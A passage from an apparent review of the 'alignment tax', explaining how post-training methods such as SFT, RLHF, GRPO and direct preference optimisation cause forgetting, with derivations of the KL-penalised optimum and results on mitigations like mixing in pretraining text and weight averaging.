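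A model usually guesses at the same questions before and after training, but the formula assumes the two sets of guesses are independent, so that a question guessed before training is no more likely than any other to be guessed afterwards. Suppose training changed nothing, and the model guessed at the same 40 questions both times. It would get about 10 right each time, but mostly a different 10. About 7.5 of its earlier lucky answers would now be wrong, and the correction would remove only 3 of these, leaving 4.5 that would look like forgetting.

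Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times to check whether guessing had distorted their results. They made a second measure from the questions on which pairs of runs agreed, which filters out many of the guesses. This measure correlated closely with the corrected counts across the tests, so guessing is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though small differences between models may not be meaningful.

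### Losses at each stage of training

The researchers applied the count to widely used open models and about 100 subject tests. They called forgetting low if it affected under 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. These are some of their corrected totals:

| Further training | Model | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
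| More pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Brief reasoning training of an assistant | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
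| Long reasoning training of an assistant, mixed subjects | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Long reasoning training of an assistant, code only | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B resembles the invented example. Turning the base model into an assistant changed its overall score by less than a point, but its answers to more than a tenth of the questions went from right to wrong. The changes varied by subject, and in mathematics it gained on 19.3% of the questions and lost on 7.3%. In the group the researchers named Culture, it lost on 25.3% and gained on 3.9%.

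The Culture group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The Knowledge group, where Llama lost on 20.6% of the questions, includes a task about counting objects. The losses in these groups may be real, but they are weak evidence that alignment erases a model's knowledge of human culture.

Base models were also given worked examples to show the format, while assistants got instructions and no examples. The researchers think much of the gain comes from assistants using abilities they already had, and the losses likewise may not mean that abilities have disappeared. Published assistants have usually had several kinds of post-training, so these counts can't isolate the effect of preference training.

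Teaching a base model to reason produced about as much forgetting as instruction tuning but larger gains, around 50 percentage points on mathematics problems where the model writes out its own answer. The one clear exception was Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B, which went from right to wrong on 21.4% of questions, mainly because it often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

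For models that were already assistants, the breadth of the training data seems to have mattered most. OpenThinker3 and the Nemotron model both started from the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B, but OpenThinker3, trained on mixed subjects, lost about half as much as the Nemotron model, trained only on code. Part of the Nemotron model's loss again came from format, since it often embedded its answers in Python. Brief training on small datasets changed little except performance in mathematics.

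Larger models forgot somewhat less overall. Among the Qwen2.5 assistants, forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. But in the Knowledge group it rose from 6.8% to 15.3%, with a peak of 23.4% at 14 billion. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2022 results, size helped on average but not with recall of facts.

Harmon's team found mostly low to moderate forgetting in the models people use, less than much earlier research would suggest. Many studies of forgetting train a model on one narrow task after another and often report severe damage, whereas commercial developers mix many kinds of data.

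Some evidence suggests that reasoning training can improve recall. A 2025 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs*, found that reasoning models were better than their base models at retrieving structured facts such as medical codes. Prompting the weaker models to work down the hierarchy step by step closed much of the gap. Those models apparently already had the facts, and training improved the ability to find them. Whether reasoning training helps or harms recall therefore depends partly on whether a model can reach a fact in steps or has to retrieve it directly.

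### Changes that are not wrong answers

A model can still answer questions correctly after further training and yet become worse to work with. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured this in seven assistants from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. They trained each one further on legal or medical material, using SFT, direct preference optimisation, or both in sequence. They tested what the model could do with a good prompt, what it did by default, and how reliably it carried out instructions. They combined 28 existing benchmarks and reported each result as a percentage change from the original assistant, so their figures are not comparable with Harmon's, which are shares of questions.

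Tests of general knowledge and instruction following can miss a large loss in other abilities. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the damage. In a comparison under matched conditions, it lowered the measures by about 13% on average, while direct preference optimisation lowered them by 2% to 3%. Preference training after SFT also reversed some of the losses. After SFT on legal data, Llama models lost 29.4% on the multilingual tests and 16.6% at keeping track of a conversation over several turns. Gemma models became far more likely to give up on a task whose instructions were incomplete.

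This differs from OpenAI's results, where reinforcement learning did more harm than SFT, but the two studies are hard to compare. Thede's team measured the abilities that finished assistants lost in a further round of specialist training, and never compared those assistants with their base models. The two studies also used largely different methods and tests. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning among reasoning models, though those models also differed in their data and starting points.

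Not every change that *CapTrack* records is a loss. SFT shortened Llama and Gemma models' answers by more than a third and removed much of their formatting. A lawyer might prefer them that way, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drift depends on the application. If the alignment tax means lost ability, a change of style counts only when it makes the answers less useful.

Later training can evidently reduce alignment as well as ability. Preference training on the legal data made Llama models about 7% less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even though nobody intended to weaken their safety training.

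### Who can measure the tax

Repeating Harmon's count requires the model's answers to the same questions before and after training. Outsiders can get these for Qwen and Llama because Alibaba and Meta published both versions. The companies behind the strongest closed models generally keep their base models private, so outsiders cannot run the test on them.

System cards, the documents developers publish with a new model, can fill this gap only if they also report results for the base model. High scores for the finished model can't show whether there was a tax, and neither can an improvement over the previous release, which may have started from a weaker base. Average scores for the base and finished models would not be enough either, because they can hide losses on individual tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two averages would have been less than a point apart.

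## Why training on preferences disturbs other abilities

Most of a language model's weights contribute to many kinds of output, such as French, arithmetic and polite replies. An update that makes one reply more probable therefore also changes replies to unrelated prompts.

### Shared weights

A model with two weights can show how training on a new task disturbs an old one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. The old task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and the weights (1, 0) do this. The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 1), where the model currently outputs 1. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error. Both weights influence the new output equally, so both rise by 1, to (2, 1). The model now outputs 3 on the new task, as it should, but it outputs 2 instead of 1 on the old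 task.

The weights (1, 2) would have solved both tasks. Nothing in training pushed gradient descent toward them, because the training data no longer included the old task and mistakes on it did not increase the loss.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference, now usually called catastrophic forgetting. It is easy to produce in a small network. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise ten kinds of clothing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The network learned the second task almost perfectly, but its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%, not far above guessing.

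Large language models rarely lose this much in post-training, but the cause is the same. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used customers' prompts, nearly all in English, so hardly any updates depended on how well the model translated French.

### Reward minus drift

The usual safeguard in RLHF is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

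J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and r(y) is the reward for a response y. E[r(y)] is the average reward over responses drawn from the policy. The KL divergence is the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over all responses. The number β sets the size of the penalty on this divergence, so a small β lets the policy move far from the reference model for a little extra reward.

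We can work out exactly which policy is best. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, starts by writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and combining the two terms:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability, because its values do not add up to 1 across the responses. Dividing by their total, Z, fixes this and gives a new policy:

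π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π\* into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy's probabilities are therefore the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

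Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, we multiply their reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. We then divide each by their total of 2.38 to get the third row below.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 3 | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
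| Best policy at β = 5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

The policy hardly changes when the penalty for moving away from the reference model is large, but when the penalty is small, a response that the reference model would have given one time in twenty becomes the usual answer.

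Adding a constant to every learned reward does not change the resulting policy, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. But doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a reward model that exaggerates the gaps between responses will move the policy further than the developer intended.

Raising a model's average reward always moves it some distance from the original model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the best policy's gain in average reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between that policy and the original model, taken in both directions. In the example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.68 and 0.47, so the average reward rises by 1.15.

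Training tends to make a model drift further from the original than its gain in reward requires. In experiments on safety and summarisation tasks, PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation all earned substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum for the same drift. Drawing many responses from the original model and keeping the one with the highest score came close to the maximum. Some of the disturbance therefore seems to come from the training algorithms rather than the preferences themselves.

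### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) reinterpret the formula for π\* as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possibility, called the prior, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π\* is the updated belief, or posterior. Under this interpretation, training aims to revise the model's existing behavior in light of people's preferences, and that existing behavior is part of the target.

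Without the penalty, the best policy in the example would give the third response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward, because putting any probability on a second-best response lowers the average reward. A model that collapsed completely would answer every request for a frog story with the same story. The researchers cite milder cases in translation, summarisation and story writing, where maximising reward made the text less fluent or less varied.

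They conclude that RLHF works because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. This seems too strong as a general claim. More recent experiments have left out the penalty without much harm, partly because their rewards treated all correct answers as equally good and partly because real training stops well before the theoretical optimum.

The same formula leads to direct preference optimisation, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler way to train on comparisons. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and the β log Z term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The developer can therefore replace the reward in the usual comparison loss with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))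 and train the policy directly, without reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the KL constraint remains implicit in the comparison with the reference model.

### Prompts outside the training set

The formula for π\* applies to a single prompt. The training objective averages the reward and the penalty over the prompts in the training set. It includes no reward or penalty for other prompts, so the model's behavior on them depends on how changes to the shared weights happen to carry over.

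In the two-weight model, a penalty measured on the new input (1, 1) would depend only on the output for that input, w₁ + w₂. The weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give 3, so they would receive the same penalty, even though only one pair preserves the old task.

Kumar and colleagues found this gap in practice. They trained models from Qwen3-VL, an open family that handles images and text, on only navigation, only medical questions or only puzzles. When they trained the smallest model on medical questions using GRPO without a penalty, its score on the worst-affected test fell by 67%. With a KL penalty measured on the medical prompts, the worst fall was still 36%. Scores on science and reasoning tests rose in the same runs, so the average across all ten tests showed little of the decline.

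The penalty was also unreliable. When the researchers trained another model, Gemma 4 E2B, the largest drop was 52.7% with the penalty and 13.4% without it. They had not tuned each method separately for that model, so the comparison is rough.

They then penalised drift on strings of random tokens, unrelated to any task. The worst fall stayed below 10% for all three training tasks at all three model sizes. This suggests that the choice of inputs for measuring drift matters a great deal, although the new penalty also measured drift differently. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a KL penalty on earlier training data preserves the model's old predictions while it learns new material. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, text-only models forgot far less than models that also handled images, so the figures above probably overstate the risk of forgetting for an ordinary chatbot.

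### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that drift on the training prompts was a surprisingly good guide to what happens on other prompts.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. A method can seem to cause little forgetting because it has learned little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. The models trained with GRPO lost almost none of their earlier abilities, while those trained with SFT lost more the better they became at the new task. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can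 showed the same pattern.

To find out why, the researchers needed far more training runs than is practical with language models, so they trained a small network on a toy task. The network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much it forgot by how far its accuracy on clothing fell.

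Runs with SFT and GRPO fell on the same curve when the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. The best predictor was KL(π_ref ‖ π). The RLHF penalty uses the reverse order, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which did nearly as well in the toy task, at 93%.

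A correlation like this could arise if SFT happened to cause both drift and forgetting. The researchers tested this by working out which labels would make the network always right while keeping it as close as possible to the original. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning. So, at least in the toy task, forgetting depends more on the answers a network learns to give than on the algorithm used to train it.

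An invented example shows why reinforcement learning tends to produce a policy close to the original model. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and that A and C are both right. Among policies that are always right, the closest to the original drops B and keeps A and C in the same proportion, with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.36. If an SFT dataset happens to contain only answer C, a model that imitates it perfectly gives C every time. That model is also always right, but its KL divergence from the original is 1.61.

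Shenfeld and colleagues proved that a policy gradient with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that are always right. They named this tendency RL's Razor. The proof requires conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, so it explains the tendency in language models but does not guarantee it.

The researchers also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the new tasks. On a scale where 1 means that the same paragraphs remain close neighbours, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the original and the SFT model scored 0.56. Less drift on the new task went with less change on unrelated text. The researchers did not explain this relation or establish whether it holds for the largest models.

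### Learning from the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways, any of which might protect earlier abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested these differences separately on Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks, on competition mathematics and on safety. Their SFT data came from a larger Llama model.

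These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning caused a negligible loss of instruction following in a family of reasoning models.

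Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy gradient method that does not compare each response with its group, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. The remaining possible explanation was the source of the training data. GRPO and REINFORCE train on-policy, meaning they learn from responses that the current version of the model has just written.

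The responses also have to be updated as the model trains. When Chen and colleagues used SFT to train a model on correct answers it had written before training began, the model still forgot a lot. When it wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and did about as well on the new task as with ordinary SFT, or better.

These results support the main argument of *RL's Razor* but weaken its law that KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' language models, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. This is not strictly comparable with Shenfeld and colleagues' 71%, which came from fitting a curve, and Chen's team estimated the divergence from just 100 examples. But there were clear exceptions to the law. For example, a small Llama model trained on general knowledge diverged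 less when it learned from its own earlier answers than from the larger model's, yet it lost 34.6 points on other tasks instead of 28.9.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that when a Qwen model was trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind its earlier abilities than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly. This may explain some of the forgetting that KL divergence does not predict. Drift on the training prompts is probably best treated as a warning sign, since two models can drift equally far and forget different amounts.

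Chen and colleagues also used a simulation to work out why on-policy training helps. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate bell curves. If the policy had a curve for each, reinforcement learning could move the new task's curve and leave the old one almost untouched, while SFT took probability away from the old curve. If the policy had only one curve, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

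On-policy training can itself cause some forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* describes an experiment that took the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model. One copy trained on the answers in their original order and another trained on them shuffled. In all six combinations of model and subject, the copy with the original order lost more of what it had learned during training. For a Llama model trained on programming, that copy had lost 12.4 points by the end, compared with 4.3 for the shuffled copy.

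The order matters because a problem the policy solves reliably drops out of training, and later updates can weaken the ability. If the policy then stops producing any right answers to that problem, it may never regain the ability.

### Rival explanations

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but explained it differently. They trained a Qwen model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best on each set by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO.

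According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's team credited negative examples. Reinforcement learning makes wrong answers less probable, while SFT only makes the example answers more probable. Shenfeld's team tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Method | Learns from the current model's outputs | Pushes wrong answers down | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
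| REINFORCE on correct answers only | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO, a form of preference tuning | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

Forgetting varied with the source of the answers, not with the use of negative examples. That is strong evidence against this explanation, though it comes from a single task.

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower forgetting to selective updates. GRPO skips questions on which all the responses score the same, while SFT pushes the model towards the example answer even if it already knows the answer or has no chance of producing it. This explanation is harder to separate from the on-policy one, because REINFORCE on correct answers also makes no update when every response is wrong. However, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained only on its own earlier correct answers still forgot a lot, which counts against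 the selective-update explanation because the model was never pushed towards anything beyond its ability.

Lai and colleagues agree that the KL penalty is not the main protection, but it still helped in their experiments. Without it, average accuracy on the seven sets fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became so unstable that they had to restart it several times from earlier versions of the model. On a test of whether the model reports objects that are not in a picture, the score fell from 86.6 to 74.2 when the model reasoned before answering.

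SimPO's poor result may not apply to direct preference optimisation, which did much less damage than SFT in Thede and colleagues' tests. Both methods usually learn from a fixed set of responses, but only direct preference optimisation compares the policy with a reference model, which may explain some of the difference.

### The InstructGPT puzzle

On most of OpenAI's tests, InstructGPT's scores fell more during reinforcement learning than during SFT, which is odd if reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Both proposed protections were in place, because PPO is an on-policy method and OpenAI also used a KL penalty.

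Part of the answer is that OpenAI ran the two methods in sequence. PPO started from the SFT model and produced responses that people liked better. The newer studies start both methods from the same model, and Shenfeld's team compared them at equal success on the new task. We cannot tell from InstructGPT's scores how much SFT would have lost if OpenAI had continued it until people liked its responses as much as PPO's. OpenAI also penalized drift from the SFT model, not from GPT-3, so the penalty did not bring the policy back towards GPT-3.

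The starting points also differed. Shenfeld's and Chen's teams took models that were already assistants and made them better at a narrow task. OpenAI had to turn a base model into an assistant, and although SFT did part of this, the model may still have been far from the target behavior when PPO began. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning begins to cause forgetting when the model starts far from its target.

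The most important difference may be the reward. Both newer studies gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the formula for π\*, this multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), so right answers keep their relative probabilities. Once the policy is always right, all its responses get the maximum reward of 1, so the reward can't increase further.

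A learned reward rarely gives two good responses exactly the same score, so training can keep shifting the policy towards the higher-scoring one even after all its responses are acceptable. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the second and third responses might both be good, but at β = 0.5 the policy gives the third about 11 times as often as the second, whereas the reference model gave the second five times as often as the third.

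The extra movement may be largely stylistic. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which several outputs express the same correct answer in different styles. SFT can disturb earlier abilities even when all its examples are correct, because the classifier also learns the examples' style. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the classifier because the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. In RLHF, the reward also depends on style, because the reward model learns from the choices of people, who care about tone, length and wording. RLHF could therefore cause the same problem as SFT, although the paper did not test this.

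### What carries over to learned rewards

The benefit of on-policy training probably carries over in part to training with a reward model. Whether the reward comes from a program or a reward model, the policy learns from responses it already gives with some probability, so an update is less likely to pull it towards responses very unlike its own. For the same reason, a developer who can get responses that people like equally well with less drift from the original model has some reason to expect less forgetting.

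The proof behind RL's Razor does not apply to RLHF, because it assumes that all successful answers are equally good. RLHF uses a graded reward, so the policy that scores highest can be far from the starting point. The small losses in the newer studies are therefore not evidence that RLHF causes small losses, and InstructGPT's losses were clearly not small.

Anthropic's larger models lost little or nothing on average after RLHF, so we can't conclude from InstructGPT's losses that training on a learned reward always damages other abilities.

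A fairer comparison would start SFT and RLHF from the same model, continue each until people liked the results equally well, and then measure how much ability each resulting model had lost on prompts unlike the training data. Repeating the RLHF run with the learned scores reduced to acceptable or unacceptable would help show how much of the loss came from using graded scores.

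## Methods for keeping abilities, and what they cost

The most direct way to stop a model from losing what it learned in pretraining is to continue the pretraining during RLHF, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Other researchers have since tried averaging the old and new weights, removing part of each update, choosing the preference data more carefully, and moving some of the alignment work into pretraining. Each method either requires more computing or limits how well the model learns the behavior people want.

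### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues called their version PPO-ptx. The policy trains on customers' prompts as before, but it also practises predicting the next token in text drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. This adds a third term to the training objective:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · E[log π(x)]

The first two terms are the reward and the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. In the third term, x is a piece of pretraining text, and log π(x) increases with the probability the policy gives that text. γ sets the weight of the third term, and OpenAI used 27.8.

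The two-weight model shows why including old tasks in the training data should help. Training on the new task alone moved its weights from (1, 0) to (2, 1) and made it fail the old task. Training on both tasks moves the weights to (1, 2), which solves both. Nobody can list all of a language model's old tasks, but general text exercises many of them at once.

OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every response the model generated, or about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With only four per response, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. Early tests suggested that people would prefer the results of using 32, but training took several times as long.

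The method removed most of the alignment tax on the largest model. These results are for prompts with worked examples, and the tax is measured against GPT-3:

| Test | Score with PPO-ptx | Tax with plain PPO | Tax with PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.93 | 17.8 | −0.2 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts) | 33.34 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| QuAC (a series of questions) | 46.99 | 9.4 | −1.6 |
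| French to English translation | 36.76 | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 82.0 | 3.2 | −2.9 |

Contractors liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as those trained with plain PPO. The larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless list SQuADv2 among the tests on which PPO-ptx still lagged behind GPT-3. It did lag when the prompt contained no examples, scoring 59.85 to GPT-3's 64.30. On DROP without examples, PPO-ptx scored 15.23, far below GPT-3's 27.53 and only about two points above plain PPO. So the pretraining text preserved an ability that examples could bring out, but it did little to restore performance on DROP without them.

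### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

A stronger KL penalty would be a simpler fix, since it needs no extra text. OpenAI tested this on its 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring drift from the original GPT model instead of the SFT model. It raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times the default, but the losses on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully disappeared, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining text, any γ of 20 or more repaired both losses, and some of those values reduced the reward only slightly.

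One would expect this if a penalty measured on customers' prompts does little to control the model's behavior on other inputs. The penalty was still useful for its original purpose. When OpenAI set β to 0 or 2 in PPO-ptx, contractors rated the responses poorly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

The fix also became less effective with more training. When OpenAI trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on the same two tests started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below them by the end.

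### The price in truthfulness

The third term in the PPO-ptx objective raises the probability of all pretraining text, including the many false statements in it. This may be why PPO-ptx lost some of the truthfulness that plain PPO had gained.

The largest difference appeared on TruthfulQA, the test of common myths, with a prompt that OpenAI labelled "QA + instruct". The prompt contained six sample questions with answers, and instructions to avoid myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The largest model's answers were true 94.4% of the time with plain PPO, but only 61.0% of the time with PPO-ptx.

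Many of the true answers were uninformative. Plain PPO gave answers that were both true and informative 58.8% of the time, compared with 31.5% for PPO-ptx. The difference between the two models also depended heavily on the prompt. With the sample questions alone, the share of true answers was only slightly lower for PPO-ptx (71.2%) than for plain PPO (75.5%). With the instruction alone, PPO-ptx gave more answers that were both true and informative (49.4%) than plain PPO (38.2%).

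With the sample questions, plain PPO raised the smallest model's share of true answers from 31.2% to 54.6%, but PPO-ptx left it at 29.7%. A developer who mixes in pretraining text to protect reading and translation should check whether the text has also brought back habits that RLHF was meant to remove.

### Averaging old and new weights

Many developers who start from an open model cannot use PPO-ptx as OpenAI did, because they do not have the original pretraining data. Weight averaging needs only the model before RLHF and the model after it:

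θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

Here θ₀ are the weights before RLHF and θ are the weights after it. If one weight was 0.50 before and 0.70 after, then at α = 0.2 the averaged model uses 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54. The developer averages every weight this way without further training, so it is easy to try several values of α and keep the best.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared methods for keeping a model's earlier abilities, using OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data is public. They first trained the model to follow instructions. Then they repeatedly had it write several responses to each prompt, picked the one a reward model scored highest, and trained the model to imitate that response. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

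The alternatives the researchers tried included stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, penalising changes to the model's outputs, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. All of these reduced the alignment tax, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging kept more ability than nearly all of them for the same reward.

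Averaging also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when the researchers used four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. That text was still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. OpenAI used eight times as much pretraining text as RLHF data for InstructGPT, and a different algorithm, so this result does not show that averaging would have worked better for that model.

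### Why an average can beat both models

There is no obvious reason why averaging should give more than a halfway result on each task. In the two-weight model, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (2, 1) is (1.5, 0.5). At that point, the output on the new task is 2, but the correct output is 3. The output on the old task is 1.5, but the correct output is 1.

Lin and colleagues attribute the better results in large networks to the different features each model relies on. One network may recognise a dog by its shape and another by its texture. An average of the two can use both features, and both are less likely to fail at once than either one alone. Averaging should help most where the two tasks have a lot in common. In a language model, that is probably in the early layers, since a good representation of words is useful both for translation and for getting a high score from a reward model.

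They tested this by averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers and leaving the rest as they were after RLHF. Both the reward and the scores on the ability tests improved. They then divided the layers into three blocks, gave each block its own α, and searched for the combination with the highest reward while holding the average α fixed. Dividing the layers into six or nine blocks worked slightly less well, probably because the search began to fit the reward too closely.

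With this version, at an average α of 0.2, they improved two published models that others had already trained on preferences:

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

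Every number rose slightly. These figures compare each averaged model with the preference-trained one, so they do not show how much of the lost ability averaging recovered. Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2 as a general setting that does not hurt alignment, which is surprising because, according to their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made to the weights.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) reports a similar benefit. Some of the averaged models were more accurate than both the model before alignment and the model after it. Averaging also restored much of the calibration lost in alignment, so the models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

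### When averaging fails

Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of three specialised 7-billion-parameter models with those of the models they had started from, and found that this did not reliably reduce forgetting. Even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and severely damaged OpenThinker3. OpenThinker, an earlier and separate model, improved slightly overall but still got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

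Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from earlier work on merging. They averaged only two models at a time, while earlier work often combined eight or more, and their models had probably moved unusually far from their starting points. The number of models cannot explain the disagreement with Lin and colleagues, who also averaged only two. The distance the models had moved is a better explanation, because Qwen2.5-Coder had been through a great deal of further pretraining on code and OpenThinker3 through long training on reasoning.

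Averaging two good sets of weights can produce a bad one, though this is less likely when the two are close together. Suppose a very small network's output is w₁ × w₂, and the right answer is 4. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give the right answer, but their average is (0, 0), which gives an output of 0.

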